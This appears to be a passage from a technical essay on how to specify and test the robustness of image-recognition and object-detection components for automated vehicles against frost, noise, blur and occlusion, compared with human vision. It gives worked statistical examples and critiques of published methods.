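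agreement(frosted pairs with Δv ≤ 0.91) ≥ agreement(frosted pairs with Δv ≤ ε).

Since f* does not appear, nobody has to label the test images. An engineer can collect a million frames from a test fleet, add frost by computer and check the agreement straight away.

The 2022 paper's sentence on brightness refers to the labels that "humans can preserve", although the formula concerns the component. The two frost limits also fit together oddly, because between 0.84 and 0.91 the component has to keep its answers but no longer has to be as accurate as before.

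### A small worked example

Hu and colleagues illustrate both definitions with three photographs, each altered to two brightness levels. ResNet50 was right about one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Both shares are 1/3, so the model meets correctness preservation.

For prediction preservation, five of the six altered images kept the label of their original, so the score is 5/6. Because there were so few images, Hu and colleagues used the less changed half as the baseline. All three images in that half kept their labels, so the required score is 3/3. Since 5/6 is lower, ResNet50 fails. The reliability distance, which is the required score minus the score achieved, is 0 for correctness and about 0.17 for prediction preservation.

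ResNet50 failed because it changed one label. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the new label was no more or less correct than the old one. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the car uses the label.

A component can also meet prediction preservation but lose accuracy. Suppose it keeps 95% of its labels after minimal changes and 95% over the whole range, but all the labels it loses over the range were correct. Its accuracy has then fallen by 5 points, so an engineer with labelled images should check both prediction preservation and accuracy.

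### A poor component can pass

Correctness preservation requires a component to be as accurate on degraded images as it is on clear ones. A component that is right 70% of the time with or without frost passes, while one whose accuracy drops from 98% to 96% in frost fails, even though it is much more accurate in frost than the first. A program that answers "car" to every image meets both requirements because its answer never changes.

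The baseline for prediction preservation has the same weakness. A component that changes 15% of its labels after barely visible changes is allowed to change 15% over the whole range too. The requirement also becomes easier to meet if the engineer counts more of the pairs as minimally changed. If all of them count, the two sides of the formula are identical and every component passes.

Adding an absolute floor to the requirement solves the first problem. Accuracy within the tolerated range must then also be at least a fixed value a. This value could be people's accuracy on the original photographs, which the experiment has already measured, or a figure from the vehicle's safety analysis, if one can be derived. For prediction preservation, the engineer can set a floor on agreement and fix ε as a value of Δv, such as 0.02, so that ε doesn't depend on which images are in the test set.

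### Failure near the limit

Suppose a component reads 90% of clear photographs correctly. Its developer trained it mainly on light frost, and it scores 92% at every Δv up to 0.72 but only 78% between 0.72 and 0.84. If the test images are spread evenly from 0 to 0.84, one seventh of them are above 0.72, and the average score is (6 × 92 + 78) / 7 = 90%. The component passes, although it misreads 22% of images in the heaviest frost that people tolerate, compared with 10% of clear images.

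Without the gain in light frost, the average would be 88.3% and the component would fail. But an engineer who saw a 1.7-point shortfall would still not suspect a 12-point drop.

The solution is to divide the range into intervals and require the component to pass in each one. Shen and colleagues proposed a related approach in 2024, assessing robustness over the whole continuous range of visual change, but a single score for the range can still hide poor performance in part of it. The intervals should be wide enough to contain plenty of test images, since a component tested on 20 images per interval could fail an interval by chance.

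Testing each interval also shows that the original requirement is slightly too strict. In the worked example of a human performance curve, the limit was 0.75, where people's accuracy had fallen by the full 2-point margin. Averaged evenly over the range from 0 to 0.75, people are about 0.15 points less accurate than on the originals. In the last tenth of the scale before the limit, they are about 0.9 points less accurate. The people whose answers set the limit would therefore fail the requirement, so the component should be allowed the same margin they were.

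### The mix of conditions

The verdict on the same component also depends on how much heavy frost the test contains.

| Share of test images with Δv from 0.72 to 0.84 | Average accuracy | Verdict against 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.3% | Pass |
| One seventh | 90.0% | Pass |
| Half | 85.0% | Fail |

The definitions include a distribution of transformation strengths, which the engineer chooses. Hu and colleagues drew the strengths uniformly for their human experiment, but this doesn't spread the images evenly over Δv. Neither uniform strengths nor an even spread over Δv reflects how often a windshield frosts over. A developer who chooses the distribution could meet the requirement by testing mostly in light frost.

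Taken literally, the definition also skews the choice of photographs. It draws a photograph and a strength together, then discards the pair if Δv is above the limit. If one photograph stays within the limit at 80% of strengths and another at only 40%, the first counts twice as much. If the photographs that frost damages most easily are also the ones the component most often gets wrong, accuracy on the altered images would rise because fewer hard photographs remained. The test procedure in the 2022 paper avoids this by drawing the original first and then finding a strength within the range, but the definition should do the same.

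The requirement should therefore state how the test images are distributed over Δv. An even distribution is easy to reproduce. Weighting the images by how often each amount of frost occurs gives a better estimate of performance on the road, but heavy frost may be so rare that it hardly affects the average. The separate test for each interval keeps a good average from hiding poor performance in heavy frost.

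### A repaired requirement for frost

With all these changes, the correctness requirement for frost could read as follows. Divide the range from 0 to 0.84 into seven intervals of width 0.12. For each interval k,

A′ₖ ≥ Aₖ − δ and A′ₖ ≥ a.

Here A′ₖ is the component's accuracy on frosted images in interval k, Aₖ is its accuracy on the originals of those images, δ is the margin and a is the floor. Every original appears once in each interval, and the values of Δv are spread evenly within each interval. If people were correct on 95% of clear photographs and the agreed margin is 2 percentage points, the engineer might set δ to 0.02 and a to 0.93.

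The component in the example now fails for two reasons. Its accuracy in the last interval is 12 points below its score on clear images, and even its 92% accuracy in light frost is below the floor. The program that always answers "car" also fails if fewer than 93% of the photographs show cars.

With the floor, the requirement no longer isolates the effect of frost, since a component can also fail because its accuracy is poor in all weather. Reporting the two conditions separately shows the developer which problem to fix.

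### From naming objects to finding them

A self-driving car needs to know where other vehicles are, but research on reliability has concentrated on classifying whole images, according to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025). *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the two definitions to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it.

A reported car is correct if its box overlaps a real object well enough and that object is a car. Detection precision is therefore the product of two shares:

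detection precision = localisation precision × classification precision given localisation.

*Metric Decomposition*, a web page that accompanies the paper, defines both. Localisation precision is the share of boxes labelled "car" that overlap a real object well enough. Classification precision given localisation is the share of those well-placed boxes that are around cars. Suppose a detector draws 500 boxes labelled "car", 400 are well placed, and 360 of those are around cars. The two factors are 400/500 = 0.80 and 360/400 = 0.90, and their product is 360/500 = 0.72. The count of well-placed boxes cancels out, so the equation always holds.

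Recall splits into two factors in the same way, starting from the real cars instead of the reported ones. The first is the share of real cars that have a well-placed box, and the second is the share of those that the detector also labels "car".

The requirement needs to cover both precision and recall, because a detector could easily satisfy a requirement for precision alone by reporting fewer cars. On a clear day, a detector might report 90 boxes for 100 real cars and get 81 right, for a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81. If it reports only 50 boxes for the same cars in frost and gets 48 right, its precision rises to 0.96 but its recall falls to 0.48.

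Average precision does combine them. As the engineer lowers the confidence threshold for counting a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and each point on the curve splits into the same two parts. Instance segmentation, which also outlines each object, adds a third factor for the quality of the outline, given the right place and label.

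### Meeting the parts and meeting the whole

If a detector meets the requirement for each part, it also meets the requirement for detection. Let L and C be its localisation and classification scores on the original images, and L′ and C′ its scores on the altered ones. Meeting both parts means that L′ ≥ L and C′ ≥ C. Because none of the scores is negative,

L′ × C′ ≥ L × C′ ≥ L × C.

The first step uses L′ ≥ L and the second uses C′ ≥ C. The left-hand side is the detection score on altered images and the right-hand side is the score on the originals, which completes the proof.

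The proof assumes that both parts are tested on the same images, but people may tolerate more frost when finding objects than when naming them. If the limits were 0.9 for finding and 0.8 for naming, the limit for detection would be the smaller one, 0.8. Meeting the localisation requirement on average up to 0.9 does not guarantee meeting it on average up to 0.8, so *Reliability Requirements* requires each part to pass at the smaller limit as well as at its own.

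The converse is false, a possibility Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the detector from the earlier example again draws 500 boxes labelled "car" in frost, but now 450 are well placed and 369 of those are around cars.

| | Localisation | Classification given localisation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Frosted images | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.738 |

Detection precision has risen, so the detector meets the overall requirement. But it fails the classification part, and the number of well-placed boxes wrongly labeled as cars has gone up from 40 to 81. Requiring both parts is therefore stricter than requiring the whole. The stricter version makes sense when fewer mistakes of one kind can't make up for more of the other, such as when the vehicle uses an object's label to predict its path.

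### Results for object detectors

Hu and colleagues checked 13 widely used object detectors, according to the abstract published by the ESEC/FSE conference (2023). Two had the same average precision, 0.39, for detecting people in the PASCAL-VOC photographs, but differed on the parts.

| | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Localisation requirement | 0.77 | 0.81 |
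| Classification requirement | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The last two rows measure how fully each detector satisfies the requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1. They are not precision scores, so multiplying them does not give the average precision. Average precision gives no reason to choose between the detectors, but the second is slightly better at placing boxes and clearly worse at classifying the objects in them. A system that brakes for any obstacle might do better with the second detector, and a system that treats pedestrians and vehicles differently might do better with the first.

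Splitting the task also reduces the work with participants. In one experiment people find objects, and in another they name objects that researchers have already marked, with a separate time limit for each. For segmentation, *Human Experiment* describes giving participants the box and the label so that they only have to draw the outline. Hu and colleagues estimate that reusing the answers from the first two experiments in this way can cut experiment time by 33%. They collected these human data only for frost and brightness, so other conditions still need their own experiments.

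The engineer also has to state in the requirement which objects the detector must find, because the decomposition doesn't specify them. Otherwise, the supplier can exclude distant cars that the car maker includes. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* whether the detector should have to find every object within range of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, or every object of at least a certain size in pixels.

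### When a box is close enough

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a detector's box is placed. It is the area the box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A common threshold is 0.5. A box that covers half of a car's true box and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, as does a box that contains the whole true box and has twice its area.

People do not regard these errors as equal. Strafforello, Rajasekart and colleagues (2022), in *Humans Disagree With the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*, showed more than 70 participants boxes that were too small or too large, with the same IoU. Participants preferred the large boxes at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9 they mostly had no preference, because the boxes looked almost the same. They also tended to accept large boxes at an IoU of 0.3, which the usual threshold rejects. At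 0.5, they tended to accept small boxes only around large objects.

The position of the box also mattered. With the IoU fixed at 0.5, Strafforello and colleagues shifted boxes towards one end of the object. For objects with a distinct front and back, participants preferred boxes over the front, and only those boxes had a clear majority in favour.

The participants were colleagues and peers of the researchers, and they judged how the boxes looked, so their preferences are not evidence about which boxes make a car safer. On the road, however, a box that is too small leaves part of a vehicle unmarked, and a planner that relies on it may pass too close, whereas a box that is too large may cause unnecessary braking.

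An engineer can separate these errors by replacing IoU with two conditions. For example, the detector's box must contain at least 90% of the object's true box, and at least half of the detector's box must lie inside the true one. The double-sized box passes both conditions, and the half-sized one fails the first. The engineer should score people's boxes by the same rule when measuring how much frost they tolerate, because a different rule could give a different limit.

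### Requirements over several frames

All these requirements treat each image separately. Suppose two detectors each miss a cyclist in 10 of 100 frames. One misses every tenth frame and the other misses 10 in a row. They have the same recall, but at 25 frames per second the other detector goes 0.4 seconds without detecting the cyclist, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres.

An object label that keeps changing can be as harmful as missed frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, in which an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian. Different sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not assign her a consistent class, so the vehicle could not predict her path. They propose requiring that a newly detected object receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears.

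Engineers can write such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. "Always" means at every frame from now on, and "eventually" means at some later frame. Logics for perception also need a way to refer to a particular object and moment. *PerceMon* (2021) explains that its logic can freeze a point in time by storing it in a variable, then compare later frames with it.

Fainekos and colleagues give this example, where G stands for "always":

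G( x. ∀id@x, (C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → G( y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) )

At every frame, the formula stores the frame number as x and checks each object id in that frame. C is the object's class and P is the detector's confidence in that class. If the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still classify the same object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in each frame y up to five frames later.

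They applied it to the output of the SqueezeDet detector on KITTI, a collection of recorded street scenes. The detector violated the rule because it reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. Their relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian detected within 40 pixels of where the cyclist had been, since a system that still detects somebody there can at least avoid them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest another relaxation, which requires the right class in at least 4 of every 5 frames. The detector that misses every tenth frame would pass, and the one that misses 10 in a row would fail.

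Like prediction preservation, the cyclist formula needs no correct labels, but a detector can satisfy it while being consistently wrong, for example by always labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. The formula also counts a violation when a cyclist rides out of the picture, so it needs an exception for objects that have reached the edge of the frame. It also depends on a tracker, the software that gives an object the same id from one frame to the next. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new id, the formula counts a violation even if the detector detected the cyclist in every frame.

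Rules can also cover position. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a logic in which an engineer can require a car's box to overlap its earlier position, which rules out boxes that jump across the image. Checking arbitrary formulas in this logic can take an impractical amount of computation, but the researchers identify a restricted set that a computer can check efficiently. They also checked many complex rules on recorded data in a practical time.

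Some properties are hard to express through classes and boxes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, 2026) proposes writing the conditions directly in terms of a neural network's internal representation of the image, for example how similar the current view is to a target view. This avoids the extra software, which can be brittle, that turns images into labels. But for a requirement based on human vision, it would bring back the risk of circularity that comes with learned image scores.

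An engineer could combine the cyclist rule with frost by adding frost to recorded video, keeping every frame within the tolerated range, and requiring the detector to satisfy the rule in at least as many clips as it does without frost. But the limit of 0.84 comes from single photographs that people saw for a fifth of a second, and people may tolerate more frost when they watch a cyclist move. A requirement for video should therefore use a limit measured with video.

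## Testing a system and reading the result

A requirement for frost or noise covers more images than anyone could test, so an engineer tests a sample and calculates how far the result could be from the true value. In 2022, Hu and colleagues published a procedure for this and used it on 13 image classifiers.

### The 2022 test

1. Draw a batch of original images at random, allowing the same image to come up more than once.
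2. Apply the transformation to each image at a random strength, keeping the visual change (Δv) within the tolerated range.
3. Run the component on the originals and the altered images, and calculate its accuracy on each.
4. Repeat this for many batches and average the results.
5. Subtract the average accuracy on altered images from the average on originals. This gives the reliability distance.
6. Calculate the standard deviation σ from the variation between batches, and add 1.645σ to the distance. The component passes if the total is zero or less.

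The total in step 6 is an upper 95% bound. If σ correctly describes the uncertainty, the true distance is above the bound only 5% of the time. With σ₀ for the variation in accuracy on originals and σ₁ for altered images,

σ = √(σ₀² + σ₁²).

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 on recognising cars in Gaussian noise, with 200 batches of 50 images. It was right about 99.53% of the clear images and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a distance of 0.0045. With σ at 0.0061, the bound was

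0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145,

so ResNet50 failed. It also failed prediction preservation, with a bound of 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085. About two thirds of the 0.0145 comes from the allowance for uncertainty, so the verdict depends heavily on what σ measures.

### What the 0.0061 measures

In this test, σ describes how much accuracy varies from one batch to the next. At 99% accuracy, a batch of 50 images usually contains zero or one mistake, so it scores 100% or 98%. Accuracy varies less between larger batches. Running more batches gives a better estimate of σ but doesn't reduce it, although the average accuracy becomes more certain as the test includes more different images.

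The expected σ for ResNet50 follows from its two accuracies, if the images are independent.

| Images per batch | σ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0166 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 0.0083 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.006 |

The reported 0.0061 would fit batches of about 370 images, not the stated 50. Hu and colleagues may have swapped the number of batches and the batch size, because *Download DecompoVision*, the guide to the code for their later work on object detection, gives a default of 50 batches of 200 images. Even batches of 200 are too small to explain the figure fully. According to *Requirement checking method*, the guide to the 2022 code, the user can choose both numbers, and the sample command runs 2 batches of 10.

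ResNet50 fails in every row of the table because its estimated distance is already above zero. For a component closer to passing, the batch size could determine whether it passes. An engineer can avoid this by making each batch as large as the whole set of test images, so that σ reflects the uncertainty of the final result.

The formula for σ also treats mistakes on originals and altered images as unrelated, although each altered image is made from one of the originals. If ResNet50 misread every noisy image whose original it had misread, plus a few more, the difference between its two accuracies would vary only 57% as much as the formula gives. The engineer should therefore calculate the difference within each batch and take the standard deviation of those differences.

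### An unequal burden of proof

Under the 2022 method, people count as tolerating an amount of noise unless the experiment proves that their accuracy has dropped, but the component passes only if the test proves that its accuracy has not dropped.

A component that is exactly as accurate on noisy images as on clear ones meets the requirement, but it will fail the test about 95% of the time. To pass, its estimated distance has to be at least 1.645σ below zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. A larger test doesn't help, because σ and the random variation in the estimate shrink together.

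The chance is lower still if σ comes from small batches. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the clear images correctly, so a perfect score on noisy images would only bring its distance down to −0.0047. With batches of 200 images, the upper bound would be about 0.003, and ResNet50 would fail despite the perfect score. It could pass with that score only if the batches contained more than about 570 images.

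Swapping the two rules would reverse the results. ResNet50's drop of 0.0045 is less than one σ, so the rule for people would count it as unaffected by noise. People would fail the rule for components at almost any amount of noise, because even if they were right 95% of the time with or without noise, 500 answers would typically give an upper bound of about 0.016 on their drop in accuracy.

### The same margin for both

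The solution is to require the same proof from people and the component, namely that their accuracy has fallen by no more than the non-inferiority margin δ. For people, the lower bound on their limit already provides this proof. The component passes if

distance + 1.645σ ≤ δ.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, ResNet50 passes on the published figures, since 0.0145 is less than 0.02. However, the result now depends on the batch size; by the calculation in the table above, ResNet50 would fail with batches of 50 and pass with batches of 200.

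The next table gives the chance of passing with this margin for a component that answers correctly on about 95% of clear images. The calculation treats answers on clear and altered images as independent and uses the whole test set to compute σ.

| Original images in the test | No true drop | True drop of 1 point | True drop of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 25% | 5% |
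| 2,000 | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 62% | 5% |

A component whose accuracy really drops by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing, however many images the engineer tests. A good component is much more likely to pass a large test than a small one, so the developer has a reason to use many images.

Testing several intervals of Δv separately takes more images. If a good component has a 90% chance of passing in each of seven intervals, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all seven is 48%. Raising that to 90% takes about 3,500 images per interval. The engineer can use the same originals in every interval, so the extra work is mostly computation.

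### People and models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models are often more accurate than people on lightly degraded images, but people still tend to do better under heavy blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing dataset of people's answers on distorted photographs, with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They rated each combination by how much harder it made the task for people:

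score = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to log-odds, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted images. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39. With an illustrative standard deviation of 0.5, the score is −3.1. By this measure, two distortions with the same score are equally hard for people, which is not true of two distortions with the same Δv.

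Xu and colleagues sorted the combinations into four groups by score. Models were typically more accurate than people in the first group, which is the closest to undistorted images and the most similar to a tolerated range. In the third group, people often outperformed models under low-pass filtering, which blurs an image by removing fine detail. In the fourth and hardest group, people were only guessing. The scores are rough because each combination had just four participants.

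The best models also did well on the unnatural distortions that Li and colleagues tested in 2025. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers averaged over five distortion strengths.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Glitches | Luminance checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 |
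| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 |

EVA-G, a large image classifier, did better than the best person overall but worse on the mosaic and the glitches. Its lead comes from the checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares, and from two distortions that cover parts of the image. A model can therefore outperform people overall but do worse in some conditions, so each condition needs its own test. ResNet-50, an older design, did much worse than people on every distortion.

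Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer measures how models cope with unfamiliar images, because models now see blur and noise in training. This matters if a developer uses a good result in frost as evidence about untested conditions, but not if the requirement is only about frost, which a component is allowed to learn to handle in training.

### Vision-language models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better. Xu and colleagues found that models of this kind made the most human-like mistakes across difficulty levels, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

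When a vision-language model gives the same answer for a clear image and a degraded one, the result can be misleading. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and compared the answers of three models on twelve benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 12 to 28 percentage points between the clear images and the strongest blur, yet many answers never changed, even when object outlines were indistinguishable. A model can keep its answer because it recognises the object through the blur, or because it never used the blurred detail and partly guessed from the question. An engineer could check by asking the same questions with a blank image. Answers that still don't change are not evidence that the model can see.

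A model's own estimate can't replace a test either. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose as images got worse. Under blur, 24 of 25 open models predicted a drop, but 23 of them overestimated it, often predicting a fall to zero accuracy. For nearly every model, the average drop of the other models was closer to the actual result than the model's own prediction. Proprietary models predicted their losses better than open ones, but no better than this average did.

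*DistortBench* (2026) compares how well these models and people can name the distortion in an image. Three people who judged 256 images always identified Gaussian blur, but identified white noise only 37.5% of the time. They recognised the over-smoothing left by noise removal 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. But identifying blur is a different skill from recognising a car through it, so these results can't replace a test of recognition.

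### The 2022 results

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The researchers say this is because nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate. But the test was also nearly impossible to pass for a model that already classified 99.5% of clear images correctly.

The sizes of the drops are more informative than the verdicts. The six ImageNet classifiers lost an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the tolerated range, well within a 2-point margin. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers lost between 0.8 and 8.0 points.

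A classifier could miss many cars and still reach these accuracies, because cars make up only one tenth of CIFAR-10. If the test had the same mix, a classifier that missed 80% of the cars and made no other mistakes would score 92%, slightly above the 91.3% that the worst CIFAR-10 classifier scored under changes in contrast. The engineer should therefore count the component's missed cars separately, as with the cars people miss.

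Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which alter images at five fixed strengths. For JPEG compression, a classifier called RLAT ranked first of seven on the benchmark but fifth by its drop in accuracy. For Gaussian noise, a version of ResNeXt101 ranked first of six on the benchmark and on correctness preservation, but fifth on prediction preservation.

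Some of these differences may be due to chance. The six distances for prediction preservation in noise ranged only from −0.0002 to 0.0011, but σ for ResNet50 was 0.0045. The rankings could also differ on identical images, because the benchmark ranks models by their accuracy on altered images, while the reliability distance measures how much accuracy they lose.

### Comparing whole performance curves

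In 2024, Shen and colleagues instead compared the full performance curves of people and models, so they didn't need to choose a limit. This requires test images across the whole scale of Δv. ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur images cover only 56% of the scale, mostly in the middle, while the new test set covers 97%.

Testing on only part of the Δv range can change which model looks better. On ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise, nearly all of which have a Δv above 0.5, a version of ResNet50 called SIN scored higher than one called SIN_IN_IN, but SIN scored lower over the full range.

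To estimate a curve, Shen and colleagues divide the scale into 40 intervals and calculate the share of correct answers in each interval that has enough images. They then fit a smooth curve that starts at the accuracy on the original images and never rises. The area under the curve is the average accuracy if every amount of visual change is equally common.

They use two indices to compare a model with people. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of people's performance the model matches, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds theirs:

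HMRI = 1 − A(h>m) / A(h)

MRSI = A(m>h) / A(m).

A(h) and A(m) are the areas under the curves for people and the model. A(h>m) is the area between the curves where people do better, and A(m>h) is the area between them where the model does better. An HMRI of 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every amount of change.

In an invented example, people are right 95% of the time up to a Δv of 0.8 and 50% of the time above it. A model is right 85% of the time in the first range and 60% in the second. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.86 for people and 0.80 for the model. People are more accurate by 0.10 over the first 0.8 of the scale, an area of 0.08, so HMRI is 1 − 0.08/0.86, or about 0.91. The model is more accurate by 0.10 over the remaining 0.2, an area of 0.02, so MRSI is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025.

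Unlike correctness preservation, HMRI gives a low score to a model that is equally poor in all conditions, because the model's curve is far below people's. However, HMRI is an average, so it can hide a sharp drop in heavy frost, and it includes images that people can hardly recognise. An engineer using HMRI alongside a requirement should calculate it only up to the human limit and still check each interval.

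### Results for 21 models

For Gaussian noise, no model in the 2024 study reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three best, DINOv2-giant, DeiT-B and a large ConvNeXt model, were more accurate than people only above a Δv of 0.85. Much of that lead is outside the range a requirement would cover, because the 2022 limit for Gaussian noise was 0.91 on an easier task with two possible answers.

The same three models reached an HMRI of 1 for prediction consistency, the share of answers that stay the same after a change to the image. This comparison favours the models because a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so its curve starts at 100%. The human figure compares answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about an unaltered photograph. This difference in measurement probably explains at least part of why all 21 models scored higher than people at low noise.

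The gap between people and models was largest for blur. Xu and colleagues' result for low-pass filtering, which comes from separate human data, suggests that the weakness is not specific to the 2024 experiment. Blur should therefore be among the first conditions an engineer tests.

### Retraining on the tested conditions

Shen and colleagues also retrained two of the models on altered images, starting from about 12,000 ImageNet training photographs. These are the accuracy results for a standard ResNet50.

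| Transformation | HMRI before | HMRI after |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.521 | 0.690 |
| Glass blur | 0.569 | 0.770 |
| Median blur | 0.635 | 0.828 |

Five passes through the training images were usually enough to produce some improvement, so a developer whose component fails may be able to improve it with little retraining. Even after retraining, ResNet50 still performed much worse than people on all three.

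The training and test images used the same transformations, so part of the gain may come from learning how the software draws frost. Such gains can be large. When Li and colleagues trained a model on their own distortions, its accuracy on the mosaic rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, probably because it learned to use cues that people don't. An engineer can check for this by testing the retrained component on frost from a different program and on photographs through a real frosted windshield.

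### What formal verification could add

Testing finds failures in a sample, whereas formal verification tries to prove mathematically that there are none in a defined set of images. Hu and colleagues noted in 2022 that existing methods covered only barely visible changes. Local robustness, still the standard property to prove in 2026, is also limited to such changes, so a proof of it doesn't cover heavy frost.

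A wide range is easier to handle when the transformation has a single parameter. If p is a fixed frost pattern and c is its strength, a simple blend gives the altered image

x′ = (1 − c)x + cp.

As c increases, x′ moves along a straight line between the photograph and the frost pattern. A verifier would only have to prove that the label stays the same along this line, up to the strength at which Δv reaches the limit. Proving this for Gaussian noise is much harder because every pixel can change separately.

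Even a successful proof for frost would apply only to one photograph and one frost pattern. Verification could replace the random choice of frost strengths, but the engineer would still need a statistical test, because the requirement concerns average accuracy over all the photographs the component might process. This would mean running the verification on a sample of photographs and estimating from the results how often the label stays the same.

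## Occlusion, viewpoint, darkness and fog

Δv doesn't suit occlusion or unusual viewpoints, because it is a score for the whole image and compares two versions of it position by position. Frost and blur leave everything in the scene where it is, but a parked van that hides half a pedestrian, or a lorry lying on its side, changes which parts of an object the camera can see. Δv also depends only on pixel values, and you can't tell from those how much light reached a driver's eye at night. For fog, visibility in metres is more useful because a car can measure it while driving.

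Each of these conditions therefore needs its own scale, and researchers have to measure people's limits again on that scale.

| Condition | Scale | What else the requirement must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Share of the object hidden, in % | Which parts are hidden |
| Viewpoint | Angle from a familiar view, in degrees | The direction in which the object has turned |
| Darkness | Light and contrast reaching the eye | Headlamps, glare and clothing |
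| Fog | Visibility, in metres | Distance to the object, and day or night |

### Partly hidden objects

People can recognise an object from a small part of it. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles in which only randomly chosen parts of the object were visible. Each picture appeared for 25 to 150 ms, and participants then picked one of the five categories. They were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with about 10% visible. Guessing would give 20%. Corrected for guessing, the two recognition rates are about 75% and 49%.

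How the experimenter hides the object affects the result. Participants did better when they could see a black surface covering the object than when parts of it were missing. An engineer who cuts pieces out of photographs may therefore measure a lower tolerance for occlusion than one who pastes a parked car in front of a pedestrian, and the parked car is closer to what drivers see.

In some trials, a noise mask followed the picture. The mask greatly reduced accuracy on partly visible objects at exposures of up to 100 ms, but it affected whole objects only at the shortest exposures. Comparing partly hidden objects with whole ones under the same time limit therefore doesn't cancel out the mask's effect, and an occlusion limit measured this way may be too easy for the component to meet.

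Tang and colleagues also tested five neural networks, including AlexNet and ResNet50. They did about as well as people on whole objects but worse when less than 40% of the object was visible. The classifier that sorted each network's internal responses into the five categories was trained only on whole objects, and the networks date from 2015 or earlier. Newer models such as EVA-G cope better with missing parts.

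### Why a percentage is not enough

Hiding slightly more of an object can make it suddenly unrecognisable. Funke and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer identify the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 0.71 (for example, from 0.9 to 0.2) between the smallest recognisable patch and the slightly reduced version.

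For computer models, the drop on the same patches was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues chose the patches at the point where human recognition collapses, and a model may collapse at a different point, so the smaller drop doesn't show that models lose accuracy more gradually than people. The human result matters more for setting a requirement, because two photographs can show nearly the same percentage of a pedestrian when only one is recognisable, and a performance curve averaged over many photographs would hide this.

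Some parts also identify an object better than others. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* gives the thought experiment of a hammer, which people would presumably recognise more easily from its head than from its wooden handle. The same question applies to pedestrians. A parked car and the raised tailgate of a van may each hide half of the body, but the car leaves the head and shoulders visible, while the tailgate can leave the legs.

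Suppose, as an invented example, that people recognise 94% of pedestrians whose lower half is hidden and 74% of those whose upper half is hidden. If the experiment uses equal numbers of both, accuracy at "50% hidden" is 84%. If nine in ten pedestrians have their lower half hidden, it is 92%. The limit would therefore change with the mix of photographs, even if people's eyesight stayed the same.

Pedestrian datasets mostly grade occlusion by how much of the person is hidden. In the Caltech Pedestrian benchmark, a large collection of video from a moving car, a person is partially occluded if 1% to 35% of the body's area is hidden, and heavily occluded if 35% to 80% is hidden. The most commonly reported score excludes heavily occluded people. KITTI has only verbal grades (fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown). In both datasets, a person with hidden legs and a person with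 a hidden head can receive the same grade.

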